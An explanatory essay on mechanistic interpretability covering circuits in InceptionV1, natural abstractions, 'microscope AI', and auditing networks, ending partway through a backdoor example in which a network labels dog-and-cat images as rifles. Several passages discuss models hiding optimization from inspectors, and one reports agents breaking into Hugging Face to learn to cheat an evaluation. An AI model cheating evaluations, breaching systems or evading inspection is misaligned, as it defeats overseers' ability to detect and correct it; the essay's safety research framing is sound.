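Evan Hubinger recommended *Zoom In* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical safety research, on the day it came out. Hubinger had already described Olah's wish for machine learning to become more like a natural science, and saw the article as a big step in that direction. Hubinger most liked that the three claims were concrete and testable, so other people could build a field on them. Once researchers establish that networks contain meaningful features and circuits, finding a new circuit is legitimate science, especially if the same circuit turns up in many networks.

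The article describes a field with no agreed way of judging results. Researchers from a machine learning background wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, while others wanted to run studies with users. Olah and colleagues suggested treating a network more like an organism in biology, by making claims about it that could turn out to be false. Such claims are hard to make about the behaviour of a whole network but much easier to make about a circuit, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In the invented arch detector from the previous section, for example, changing the weight of 3 to −3 lowers the sum for a perfect arch from 7 to 1, which anyone can check on paper.

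Small claims about circuits, such as an account of how one curve detector works, have the advantage that they can fail a test. The claim that trained networks are understandable in principle is much harder to refute, because someone who fails to understand a network can always say they need more time or better tools. The circuits work could therefore be good science without settling the question that safety researchers were asking.

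Rohin Shah reviewed the series in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021, after several more articles had come out, and was impressed. He was often convinced by the first three kinds of evidence, and the researchers then presented three more. He thought that rebuilding a circuit of 50,000 weights from scratch was a good validation of the method, and found it a bit shocking how much it helped to "name" each neuron with a picture of what it responds to. He also noted that 50,000 is far fewer than the billions of weights in a large language model, and called universality the most speculative of the three claims, supported only by anecdotes. Shah praised the method highly but didn't say that anyone had shown a whole network to be readable.

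### The Game of Life and SHA-256

Commenters on Hubinger's post soon began discussing whether some computations are impossible to interpret. One asked whether Conway's Game of Life is interpretable when it starts from a random grid. Each cell in the grid is either live or dead. At every tick, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and all other cells die or stay dead. It is easy to predict a single cell's next state, but the only obvious way to find out whether that cell will be live after a million ticks is to simulate every cell that could affect it.

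Conway's Game of Life is a difficult case for the circuits approach, because a person can understand every part of it fully and still not know what the whole will do.

Another commenter replied that the question missed the point, because trained networks are not arbitrary computations. Plenty of computations probably have no readable structure. SHA-256, for example, is a standard function that turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint. Each step is a simple operation on bits, but the designers combined the steps so that changing one bit of the file flips about half the bits of the fingerprint, in no pattern that anyone can use. Trained networks, by contrast, learn from the real world, which contains things like trees and cars that recur, differ in their small details and behave in similar ways. Unlike a random Life grid, a network that learns from such a world may well reflect its structure,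 and Olah's team was recovering that structure from the network.

Other participants noted that even Life has many stable patterns, and that a program called HashLife exploits the repetition. According to LifeWiki's *HashLife*, Bill Gosper created the algorithm in 1984. It stores small patterns with their outcomes so that it never has to work out the same one twice. For example, a 16-by-16 tile determines the state of its central 8-by-8 block four ticks later, because influence travels only one cell per tick. By storing such results for larger and larger tiles, HashLife reached roughly the six-octillionth generation of one pattern, a carefully built and highly repetitive computing machine, in under 30 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. There is less to exploit in a random grid, at least at first, and SHA-256 is designed so that there is nothing to exploit.

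Being a neural network guarantees very little about whether a system can be understood, so the argument that trained networks are understandable has to depend on the world. The post *Mechanistic interpretability is being pursued for the wrong reasons* criticises the kind of research that the Circuits thread represents, which explains networks through the workings of their parts. It treats neural networks as circuits in the theoretical computer science sense, arrangements of simple operations, and advises readers to forget about neural circuits in the brain. Such circuits can detect curves, but they can also compute SHA-256. There must be some further reason to expect tidy concepts inside a network, and it would most obviously come from the training data.

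The reply about the real world is a good reason to expect readable features. It is a weaker answer to the original worry, which was whether understanding the parts is enough to understand the whole. An image classifier is an easier case than the Game of Life because it passes each picture through a fixed number of layers and then stops, so anyone can run it to see its output. But people want an explanation to predict how the network will behave on pictures they haven't tried, and a correct description of every neuron doesn't automatically let them do that.

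A network might also behave as though it had learned the world's structure without containing anything that corresponds to it. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) offers a formal definition that would distinguish the two cases, using a robot as an example. A camera, α, turns the state of the world into an input, and the network computes a function, f, from that input to motor commands. Another function, φ, reduces the state of the world to a simpler model, M, such as the distance to the nearest wall, which is enough to determine how the robot moves. The network uses M if one can split f into two stages, joined by an intermediate space, Z, and find functions that connect these stages to the model's so that both routes always give the same result.

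What this test can show depends heavily on how complicated the connecting functions are allowed to be. If there is no limit, the function that reads the distance off Z could find the wall itself, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the network had found it. With sensible limits, a test like this can confirm one piece of world structure at a time, but it can't show that the network contains nothing else.

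### Natural abstractions

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, August 2020) developed a similar thought into a theory of why networks learn concepts that people recognise. John Wentworth, a writer on AI alignment, began with a case in which they wouldn't. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest would predict the forest extremely well and contain everything there is to know about trees, but no simple part of it would represent "tree". Good prediction is therefore not enough to produce readable concepts. Yet in some real networks, a single neuron or direction does respond to trees. Wentworth took this example from networks trained without labels, so it is separate evidence from InceptionV1, and reported seeing the same thing across a reasonable variety of designs and datasets.

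Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest. A tree's general branching pattern gives information about other trees of the same kind, but the exact position of each molecule in its bark makes no detectable difference at the other end of the forest, because the random motion of the air masks its effect. If x is the full state of the tree and y is something distant, then s(x) is a good summary when P(y | x) ≈ P(y | s(x)), meaning that knowing all of x predicts y hardly any better than knowing the summary. Real networks have nowhere near enough capacity to track molecules, so a network that predicts well will have to use summaries. Wentworth expected very different systems to arrive at much the same summaries, and expected people to use these summaries too.

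Wentworth estimated, as a considered guess, a roughly 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would develop a simple internal counterpart of human values. That is a far more ambitious claim than saying they would develop one for "tree".

If the theory is right, it would explain why curve detectors keep appearing in different image classifiers, and findings from InceptionV1 would be more likely to apply to other networks. But the theory is about concepts, and it explains much less about the weights that connect them. A network could have a clean direction for "tree" but compute it through weights too tangled to understand. Wentworth also doubted that people would necessarily recognise the counterpart of human values if they found it, since nobody knows exactly what sort of mathematical object to look for.

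Critics later agreed that it was worth finding out whether universality is true, but were not convinced that Wentworth's theoretical approach was a good way to do it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

### How much of InceptionV1 did anyone understand?

The ten curve neurons make up 0.1 per cent of the about 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1. The hand-built circuit that leads up to them covers about 50,000 weights, around 1 per cent of the network's several million.

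A fairer measure is the share of all neurons that Olah counted as understood, which is 3,000 of about 10,000, or 30 per cent. About 845 of these are in the first five layers, where 80 per cent of the 1,056 neurons are understood. That leaves roughly 2,155 understood neurons among the other 8,944, or 24 per cent.

Understanding 30 per cent of the neurons means understanding much less than 30 per cent of the program, because interpreting a weight requires understanding both of the neurons it connects. If the understood neurons were scattered at random, a reader could interpret 64 per cent of the weights in the early layers (0.8 × 0.8), but only about 6 per cent in the later ones (0.24 × 0.24). Fewer than one in a thousand chains of five neurons through the later layers would be readable from end to end. The real figures are probably better, because the team tended to follow connections from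 one neuron to the next.

The findings cover few of the network's neurons, but a small sample can still be strong evidence about a large population. If the team had picked ten neurons at random and understood all ten, the result would support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that at least 74 per cent of the network's neurons can be understood. But the ten curve detectors are near-copies of one another, and the team picked them partly because curves are a convenient test case. They are therefore closer to one draw than to ten, and one success in one draw supports a figure of only at least 5 per cent. The high-low frequency detectors and the dog head detectors are further successes of different kinds, while the polysemantic neurons are counterevidence.

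Some of the hard cases have since become easier. Gorton found cleaner features with sparse autoencoders, which gives decent support to the hope that much of the difficulty comes from looking at the wrong units. But in 2026 Fel and colleagues described a continuous loop of curve angles, which means that an interpretation can pass many tests and still divide the network in the wrong places.

### The objection from residual networks

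Another commenter under Hubinger's post thought that the success of residual networks, or ResNets, counted against the circuits picture. In an ordinary network, each layer passes on only its own output. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so activations x become x + F(x). This makes it practical to train networks with very many layers, each of which may change the activations only slightly. The commenter thought this looked much more like a continuous "massaging" of the data than like a decision tree that a person could follow.

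Later measurements partly support this. *Residual Alignment* (2023) studied trained ResNet classifiers by approximating each block with a linear function. As an input moves through the network, its successive representations lie at equal intervals along a straight line in activation space. Different blocks also change the representation in matching directions. In such a network with 50 blocks, each does roughly a fiftieth of the work, so it is hard to point to the place where the network builds a dog's head out of eyes and a snout.

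However, Olah and colleagues had found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in a ResNet, so at least some early features persist when the design changes. Gradual movement along a line can also be readable, because a line in activation space has a direction, and *Zoom In* identifies features with directions. If 50 blocks each add a little to a running total for "dog", a person can still name what they are adding. The circuit is harder to understand, because the reasons for adding it are spread across 50 sets of weights. The objection therefore seems stronger against the claim that networks contain readable algorithms than against the claim that they contain readable features.

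Residual connections do more than help with training. *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (2025) argues mathematically that adding them changes the set of functions a network can represent. Its experiments compare networks that have both long and short paths with networks that have only long ones. The mixed networks did better even where the two kinds were about equally easy to train, which suggests that they may suit real-world data better. If so, a ResNet and a plain network trained on the same photographs may arrive at different solutions, and someone who understands one can't assume that the other works the same way.

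### Concepts that are present but hard to recover

Chris Olah observed that stronger image models tend to have clearer concepts than weaker ones, and expected this to continue up to about human level. In his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan replied that even if networks use human-like concepts, a concept that is easy to understand can still be hard to find at the level people have access to. People easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover the details from the wiring and chemistry of a brain.

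The comparison is a bit unfair to interpretability, because a researcher can record every activation in a network, change any weight and rerun the same picture as often as they like. A neuroscientist can do none of this with a living brain. But the basic point holds, and Filan had an example from networks. Feature visualization produces bizarre pictures that resemble nothing when it has a wide enough range of images to search. Filan took this as a sign that people do not really know what these neurons represent. The Clarity team had six other kinds of evidence for the curve detectors, including the weights, but Filan's doubt is harder to dismiss for the neurons the team had looked at for only a few minutes.

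The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* presents the same difficulty as a thought experiment. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels across the Life grid. Scientists who have never seen one have readings from two sensors, A and B, and notice a certain A-B pattern surprisingly often. They suppose that some object causes the pattern and call it a "glider", without knowing that it consists of live cells. They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings, and it reproduces the pattern's surprising frequency. Something in the model presumably corresponds to gliders, but the scientists don't know what it would look like.

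The curve detectors were easier to understand than detectors for an unfamiliar concept would be, because everybody already knows what a curve is. Most of the team's tests relied on that knowledge, and nobody could run them for an object they couldn't describe. The high-low frequency detectors are an encouraging intermediate case, since nobody had predicted them but people recognised the idea as soon as they saw it. Studying InceptionV1 can't show whether people could also understand concepts that remain strange even after they are found, because the model learned to sort photographs into categories that people had chosen.

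### Are explanations of whole models complete and faithful?

Later researchers have mostly worked on language models, and much of their work relies on the approximations that Goh had ruled out. They commonly build a replacement model, in which features from a sparse autoencoder or something similar replace the network's own neurons. The replacement model is easier to read, but its outputs differ from the original's.

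The measured loss depends on the method of measurement. In a discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a newcomer asked how autoencoders could recover more than 90 per cent of a model's performance, as people often report, yet lose a large share of its effective compute. Effective compute here means the computing needed to train an ordinary model that performs equally well. Someone replied that it depends on what the 90 per cent is relative to.

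Both claims can be true, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a model has a loss of 2.0, that deleting a layer's activations raises the loss to 12.0, and that replacing them with the autoencoder's version gives 2.2. The autoencoder has then recovered 9.8 of the 10 points that deletion adds, or 98 per cent. But loss falls very slowly as training compute increases. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a loss that is 10 per cent higher corresponds to 1.1⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.15 of the compute. What the autoencoder left out therefore matters enough that, without it, the model performs like one trained with about a seventh of the compute.

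One participant guessed that autoencoders could still be useful, and thought people should judge them by how much they help with practical tasks. That is a sensible way to judge a tool, but it means giving up the claim that the readable version is the network, which was what made Olah's idea of reverse compilation so attractive for safety.

Explanations of single behaviours have a mixed record too. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) set out formal tests of how far a proposed circuit in a large language model preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains parts it doesn't need. It applied them to six circuits from the research literature. Synthetic circuits, coded into a model by hand, came close to the ideal, while circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria "to varying degrees". Real circuits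 may lack clear boundaries, as the dog-head chains in InceptionV1 did, with some connections going around them. In that case a short, readable description will always leave something out, and its users need to know how much.

By September 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had set out a long list of problems the field still had to solve. Its contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. In slides from 2020, Olah had proposed a more direct way to settle whether trained networks can be understood in principle. Somebody would fully understand one non-trivial network, even if it took immense effort. Olah thought this would profoundly change how people talk about neural networks, but wasn't sure how to define success. InceptionV1 was the obvious candidate, but researchers were still revising the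 account of its curve detectors in 2026.

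## Could people learn from a model instead of letting it act?

A model that predicts something well has picked up facts about it, perhaps including some that nobody knew. Someone who could read the network could learn those facts. Microscope AI, the last of Olah's four uses for interpretability, is a proposal to use models this way, as sources of knowledge for people instead of as agents, which choose and carry out actions.

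In the comments under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah credited Nick Cammarata with the name and said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea. Carter worked with Olah on the Clarity team and had written an article with Nielsen about using AI to extend human thinking. An older essay by Olah compared neural networks to telescopes. Someone looking through a telescope learns how it magnifies the sky, but what they learn about the stars is the remarkable part.

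Olah liked to explain the proposal with Google Translate. People use it as a tool to translate sentences. But a network that translates well also contains a lot of knowledge about how languages work, which its users never see. A microscope would give them access to that knowledge, so they would learn about language instead of just getting a translation.

Olah was partly reacting to other safety researchers, who often talked about avoiding a reckless race but seemed to accept that somebody had to build agents. Agents looked like the shortest path to powerful AI, but nobody had to take it.

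### From prediction to human decisions

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a procedure. Developers train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to check that it isn't performing any optimization (internal search). They then use the tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and people base their decisions on those findings.

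Suppose researchers train a model to predict from blood tests which patients will develop kidney disease. They check that it only predicts, then trace its weights and find that it gives a high score when two substances rise together. Doctors had only looked at each substance separately. The doctors test the pattern on new patients and decide whether to change anyone's treatment, without any recommendation from the model.

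This plan uses interpretability both to learn new facts from a model and to certify that the model contains no search. Certification is much harder because the researcher can't miss anything, whereas finding a single new fact is useful even if the researcher misses a thousand others.

The circuits work helped mainly with the easier task of recognizing in a model what people already knew. Olah and colleagues wrote that the circuits in InceptionV1 seemed to correspond to "facts about the world". For instance, the car detector reflects the fact that cars have windows above their wheels. People already knew this, so the team offered the high-low frequency detectors, which nobody had predicted, as a better example. *Zoom In* describes these detectors, with a "perhaps", as "a small success" for the hope that models can teach people better abstractions.

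"Small" seems right, because photographers already know that a sharp subject stands out from a blurred background. The team had found a new way to describe something fairly familiar. Olah also mentioned learning more about telling dog breeds apart than people need to know.

A microscope would be most valuable for knowledge that people don't have. Olah thought that beyond about human level, the concepts inside models would remain crisp but become alien. They would be extremely useful to anyone who absorbed them, but would take more and more effort to understand. Hubinger suspected that the difficulty came from relying on an unaided human reader, and that a person with AI assistance might be able to keep up.

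### Hubinger's four criteria

In May 2020, Hubinger judged microscope AI and ten other proposals by the same four criteria, two about safety and two about whether anyone would use the result.

Hubinger thought that even a perfect predictor probably fails on outer alignment, which requires a loss that captures what people want. He relied on an argument by the safety researcher Paul Christiano about the "universal prior", an idealised way of predicting that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter counts for about a thousand times as much. Some fairly short programs would simulate entire worlds, and some of those worlds might contain intelligent beings who want to influence whoever relies on the predictions. These beings could predict correctly until a false prediction served their purposes.

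No computer can carry out this calculation, and Hubinger noted that practical approximations to it might be completely fine. He gave a plainer reason in *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, a July 2020 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute: prediction isn't an objective that does good things for the world, so any good has to come from the people who read the model.

Microscope AI is meant to avoid the inner alignment problem, a mismatch between the model's objective and the loss, by not producing a mesa-optimizer (a learned model that is itself an optimizer). If inspectors find any optimization, they stop. Hubinger saw avoiding the problem as a major benefit, but doubted that anyone could draw a sensible line between optimizing and modelling.

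For example, suppose developers train a model to predict each next move in records of human chess games. Strong players usually choose good moves, so the model will predict better if it can work out which moves are good, and the obvious way to do that is to search. An inspector would then find much the same machinery in it as in a program that plays to win. The same could happen with a model that predicts what companies or governments do, since they also choose actions for a purpose.

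Hubinger argued that, in general, a world model that can identify the best action for an agent in a given situation probably has to run an optimization algorithm. Developers who want a "pure" world model would need to exclude such questions, find a way to answer them without optimizing, or make the optimizing safe. Excluding them would leave a model that knows very little about people. Hubinger's argument looks like the most serious objection to the safety case for microscopes, because better tools would not remove it. Even if there is a clear line in theory, inspectors need to notice when a model crosses it, before the model can hide that it has.

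A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. Hubinger was fairly optimistic about training the predictor. Developers had already trained strong predictors, including language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word of a text. It was unknown how much work it would take to extract their knowledge, but the months that the Clarity team had spent on ten curve detectors suggested it could be a lot.

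Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger thought this was perhaps the biggest uncertainty about the approach. A model used only as a microscope can't control a robot's fingers, and studying it is too slow for a factory that needs thousands of quick decisions. It might be enough for someone who makes a few important decisions, such as the head of a company. In those cases, a human decision-maker adds little to the cost, and others may even prefer to negotiate with a person.

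On the podcast, Hubinger added that a first AI system could help people build a second. They could train a microscope on information about how AI systems learn, study what it had learned, and use that to make the next system safer. If this worked, microscopes would have to compete with agents only until they had helped people make safe ones.

### Is a microscope safer than an oracle?

Safety researchers had long discussed oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Like a model that people only study, an oracle doesn't act in the world, so it isn't obvious why anyone should go to the trouble of studying a model's internals instead of asking it questions. Several commenters on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* debated this in 2019.

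Steven Byrnes thought the important safety property was that a model doesn't work out the consequences of its own outputs. Such a model can't manipulate or deceive anyone, because both require it to predict how people will react to what it produces. An agent can't have this property, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has to consider what its motor settings will do. An oracle might or might not have it. An oracle that chooses whichever answer will make the user's beliefs most accurate doesn't, because it has to model the user's reactions. To avoid this, Byrnes wanted people to build their own means of getting information out of the model, separately from its training. Interpretability tools seemed to him as good a means as any, if they revealed causes and other relationships as well as features.

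A commenter called Gurkenglas argued more simply that an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, while a microscope "cannot help but understand". It is shown a situation and builds an internal model of it, which people then extract. Olah said that this matched his own reasons.

Another commenter, Ofer, replied that developers have to train a microscope too. A microscope trained to predict the next word of a text has as much incentive to predict it correctly as an oracle has to answer questions correctly. Ofer thought the two differed mainly in what people do with the model after training, and concluded that developers should use only safe training procedures for microscopes.

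Ofer seems to be right about this. The same network can serve as an oracle or a microscope, depending on whether people read its outputs or its weights. Ignoring the outputs helps somewhat because it removes one way for the model to influence people, but it doesn't change what training has produced.

Gurkenglas answered that a microscope could be useful even if its objective were bad, because a system needs a good model of the world to pursue almost any objective. To stay safe, developers would tell it almost nothing about people, so that it couldn't tailor an attack to them. They might train it only on an abstract game such as Nomic, in which players change the rules as they go, and study the trained model to learn about AI design.

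Byrnes thought a system that knew only Nomic would be safer but dramatically less useful, since it would not understand the cause of Alzheimer's disease. Even ordinary training on real data worried him a little. He half-joked about running the training on encrypted data in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and digging out the computer to inspect it. Even then, an ambitious system might have left traps on the hard drive for whoever inspected it. He was generally optimistic that someone would find a safe training procedure, but nobody in the discussion had one.

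### Filan's test from Go

Daniel Filan proposed a practical test in his review of the same post about a year later. By then, Go players had spent a couple of years with freely available programs stronger than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. If microscope AI was promising, people should have been able to examine the inner workings of these programs and learn something about Go.

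Go players had learned from the programs which corner sequences favour which side, and could review their games using the programs' estimates of who was winning. But they had learned all of this by watching what the programs did. A few researchers had tried to visualise the programs' internals, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had drawn from them. As far as Filan knew, nobody could say whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame. This is the only part of Go that mathematicians have worked out satisfactorily, so it should have been unusually easy to check.

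Filan wasn't sure whether this reflected a failure of the approach or a lack of effort. Either way, the test is a sensible one, because players can already learn a great deal from a strong program's moves. To pass it, they have to learn something more by using the program as a microscope.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, made a direct attempt. They studied KataGo, a free program that has beaten top human players, and in particular its value network, which estimates the chance that White will win. They removed stones from the board and recorded how the estimate changed. For two stones, the effect of having them together is

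I(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none),

where v is White's advantage with only those stones present. If both stones together give 2.0, the first alone gives 0.5, the second alone gives 0.3 and neither gives 0, the combination contributes 1.2 beyond what the stones contribute separately.

The computation doubles with each extra stone, so the team chose ten stones at a time, which gives 1,024 possible boards, and left the rest of the position unchanged. Explaining a single position still took about 100 to 250 patterns, far too many to teach. The team then looked for groups of stones that appeared in many patterns, and marked 50 of them with guidance from professional players.

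Some of the results made sense to the professionals. In one position, the network gave a low value to a stone that they also considered a wasted move. Other results confused them. One group of three stones counted 1.00 in White's favour, while another group with two of the same stones counted 1.15 in Black's favour.

Zhou and colleagues present the conflicts as new insights into Go, but they could equally be artifacts of the method. Removing stones can leave boards with far more of one colour than the other, and the network's training included few such boards. The team did not test whether anyone played better after studying the patterns. The method is careful, but it treats the network as an oracle, using only its outputs on altered boards and never examining a neuron or a weight, so it doesn't really pass Filan's test.

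### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers got further with chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search that explores possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They fit linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations, to predict quantities such as whether a player still has both bishops. They wrote code for 116 such concepts and took others from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. The probes could recover many of them at least in part. The information often appeared after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and most of it formed in the first half of the network.

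A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for, and it doesn't show that the network uses the information. This study therefore shows that AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps with people's, but gives little evidence about what people could learn from it. There was one hint that AlphaZero might know something people don't. As it improved, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first, but less closely later. Perhaps it had found a better way to judge threats.

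Several of the same researchers then went looking for ideas that people didn't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, much as *Zoom In* had treated features. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had rejected. For each position, they looked for a direction v, using as few neurons as possible, such that

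v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Such a direction might represent something that AlphaZero was trying to increase. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find things it was trying to avoid.

This produced far too many candidates, so the researchers filtered them. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that mostly chose different moves in the relevant positions, training it on some examples and testing it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then checked whether the patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games described each remaining concept better than those in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

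Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 per cent.

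In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the black king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on its original square. One grandmaster called an idea from another puzzle for this concept useful but "not natural".

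The result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because by the usual formula any gains and losses that fit the published counts have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not 7. The team may have calculated the error differently, and they call the study a proof of concept.

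The study also had no comparison group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities but think the second is less likely with players at this level. For microscope AI, it matters more that the grandmasters saw only positions and moves, so a set of AlphaZero's best games, chosen without looking inside the network, might have taught them just as much. The researchers ran this comparison on the earlier version of AlphaZero but not on people, and that version learned much more from the concept examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

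Researchers used AlphaZero's internals to decide what to show the players, who worked out the meaning for themselves. Nobody wrote a clear account of any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues offer rough descriptions and warn that these may not capture the full idea. The work is still the best answer so far to Filan's challenge, although it comes from a different game. It doesn't support the safety half of the proposal, because AlphaZero searches for winning moves and would immediately fail Hubinger's check for optimization.

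### A signal in blood samples

Byrnes had used Alzheimer's disease as an example of what a useful microscope should help people understand. In January 2026, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported a finding about the disease from their study of Pleiades, a model that detects it from loose fragments of DNA in the blood. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens (small units of data) describing DNA sequences and the chemical marks on them.

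The researchers examined how Pleiades made its predictions and found that it relied mostly on the lengths of the fragments. They tested this by training a much simpler model on fragment lengths alone. It achieved an AUROC of 0.78, which means it scores a random patient higher than a random person without the disease 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The simple model also worked on an independent group of people.

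Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page about the company's work, calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that can be adapted to many tasks. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this claim, and elsewhere describes the work as a pilot study. A score of 0.78 is also far too low for a reliable diagnosis. Still, the researchers completed nearly all of the microscope procedure. They looked inside a predictor, found something that people could state in a sentence, and tested it without the predictor. Fragment length is a simple, familiar quantity, so the model's contribution was to direct people's attention to it.

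*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) examines a model of gene activity in single cells. The researchers found a geometric structure in the model's activations that corresponds to blood cell development, extracted it as a reusable algorithm, and compressed it. They describe it as the first competitive algorithm extracted from a foundation model in this way.

Findings like these have not convinced everyone that the approach is a good way to do science. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes the record as mixed and attributes this to a basic limitation, which is that interpretability explains the model and not the world. Developers normally train a model for accuracy and try to explain it afterwards. Nothing in the training pushes the model toward an organisation that would make a good scientific explanation, so it may not contain one for researchers to extract.

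Olah's view is that understanding a model has to imply understanding its data. A fair objection is that a pattern in the data may come from how the data were collected. Suppose most of the Alzheimer's samples came from a clinic that stored blood differently, and that storage affected the fragments. A model could then predict the disease very well by detecting the storage method. A perfect reading of its weights would reveal a true fact about the dataset and nothing about Alzheimer's.

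*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) reasonably suggests that researchers should treat a mechanism inside a model only as a candidate hypothesis about the world, and test it with new data or experiments, if possible without using the model. Goodfire's check on an independent group of people is a test of this kind. On this view, a microscope can save scientists a lot of time by producing good guesses, but they still have to check them.

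Learning from a model also requires someone to study its inner workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the chess study as evidence that people can learn from models as well as audit them, but notes that models are now too large to inspect by hand, so researchers have begun to automate the work. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, the idea Cammarata named would be far more practical than it seemed in 2019. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

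### Agents came anyway

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* says that Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and was mostly counting on the other uses of interpretability. He had some hope for microscopes if the machine learning field came to value understanding over test scores, or if one group of developers got so far ahead that it could use only microscopes for a while. That group could spend the time working out how to make agents safe.

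By 2026, neither had happened. AI companies had trained powerful predictors, as Hubinger expected, but they were turning them into agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. This is almost exactly what Byrnes had hoped to rule out, since the agents were working out how people would respond to their outputs. Goodfire, which had earlier used interpretability to learn about Alzheimer's disease, responded by building probes that detect signs of cheating inside a model while it works.

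## Could inspection find a hidden flaw before a model is used?

Auditing, the first use for interpretability on Olah's list, would work on whatever model developers had already chosen to build, whereas microscopes would have replaced agents. If developers found a flaw before release, they would get what *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* calls a "mulligan", a golf term for retaking a bad shot without a penalty.

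Ideally, developers would keep inspecting their models as they built more capable ones, and find problems well before release. Hubinger's one condition was that the model isn't actively trying to deceive the inspection tools. Many flaws involve no such deception. The maze agent, for example, learned to head for red things instead of doors simply because its developers never showed it a blue door.

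Retraining after a model fails inspection helps only if the new run might turn out differently. Suppose, for illustration, that one training run in five produces a flawed model, and that inspectors catch nine in ten flawed models and never reject a good one. Developers retrain until a model passes. Out of 100 runs, 80 good models and 2 flawed ones would pass, so about 2.4 per cent of the models that pass would be flawed, compared with 20 per cent of all the models trained.

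Now suppose the flaw comes from the training data, so that 99 runs in 100 produce it. Of 100 models, the same inspectors would pass the 1 good one and about 10 flawed ones, so 91 per cent of the models that pass would be flawed. Retraining without knowing the cause mostly gives the inspectors more chances to miss the flaw. Developers therefore need to find out what causes a flaw as well as whether a model has it.

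### The auditing game

The Clarity team wanted inspectors to find problems without having to "get lucky", and it measured its progress with a game. One researcher alters a network. Another gets only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at any images the network gets wrong. In Hubinger's example, the altered network labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle.

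Ordinary testing would probably miss this. ImageNet models choose among a thousand labels, which makes 499,500 possible pairs, and a tester has no reason to think the trigger is a pair. Someone who can read the weights could start from the wrong answer and work backwards toward the trigger.

Here is an illustration of how that might go, not an account of a game that anyone played. The attacker can't simply connect the dog and cat features to the rifle score, because a dog alone would then raise it. They need a neuron that responds only to both together, such as

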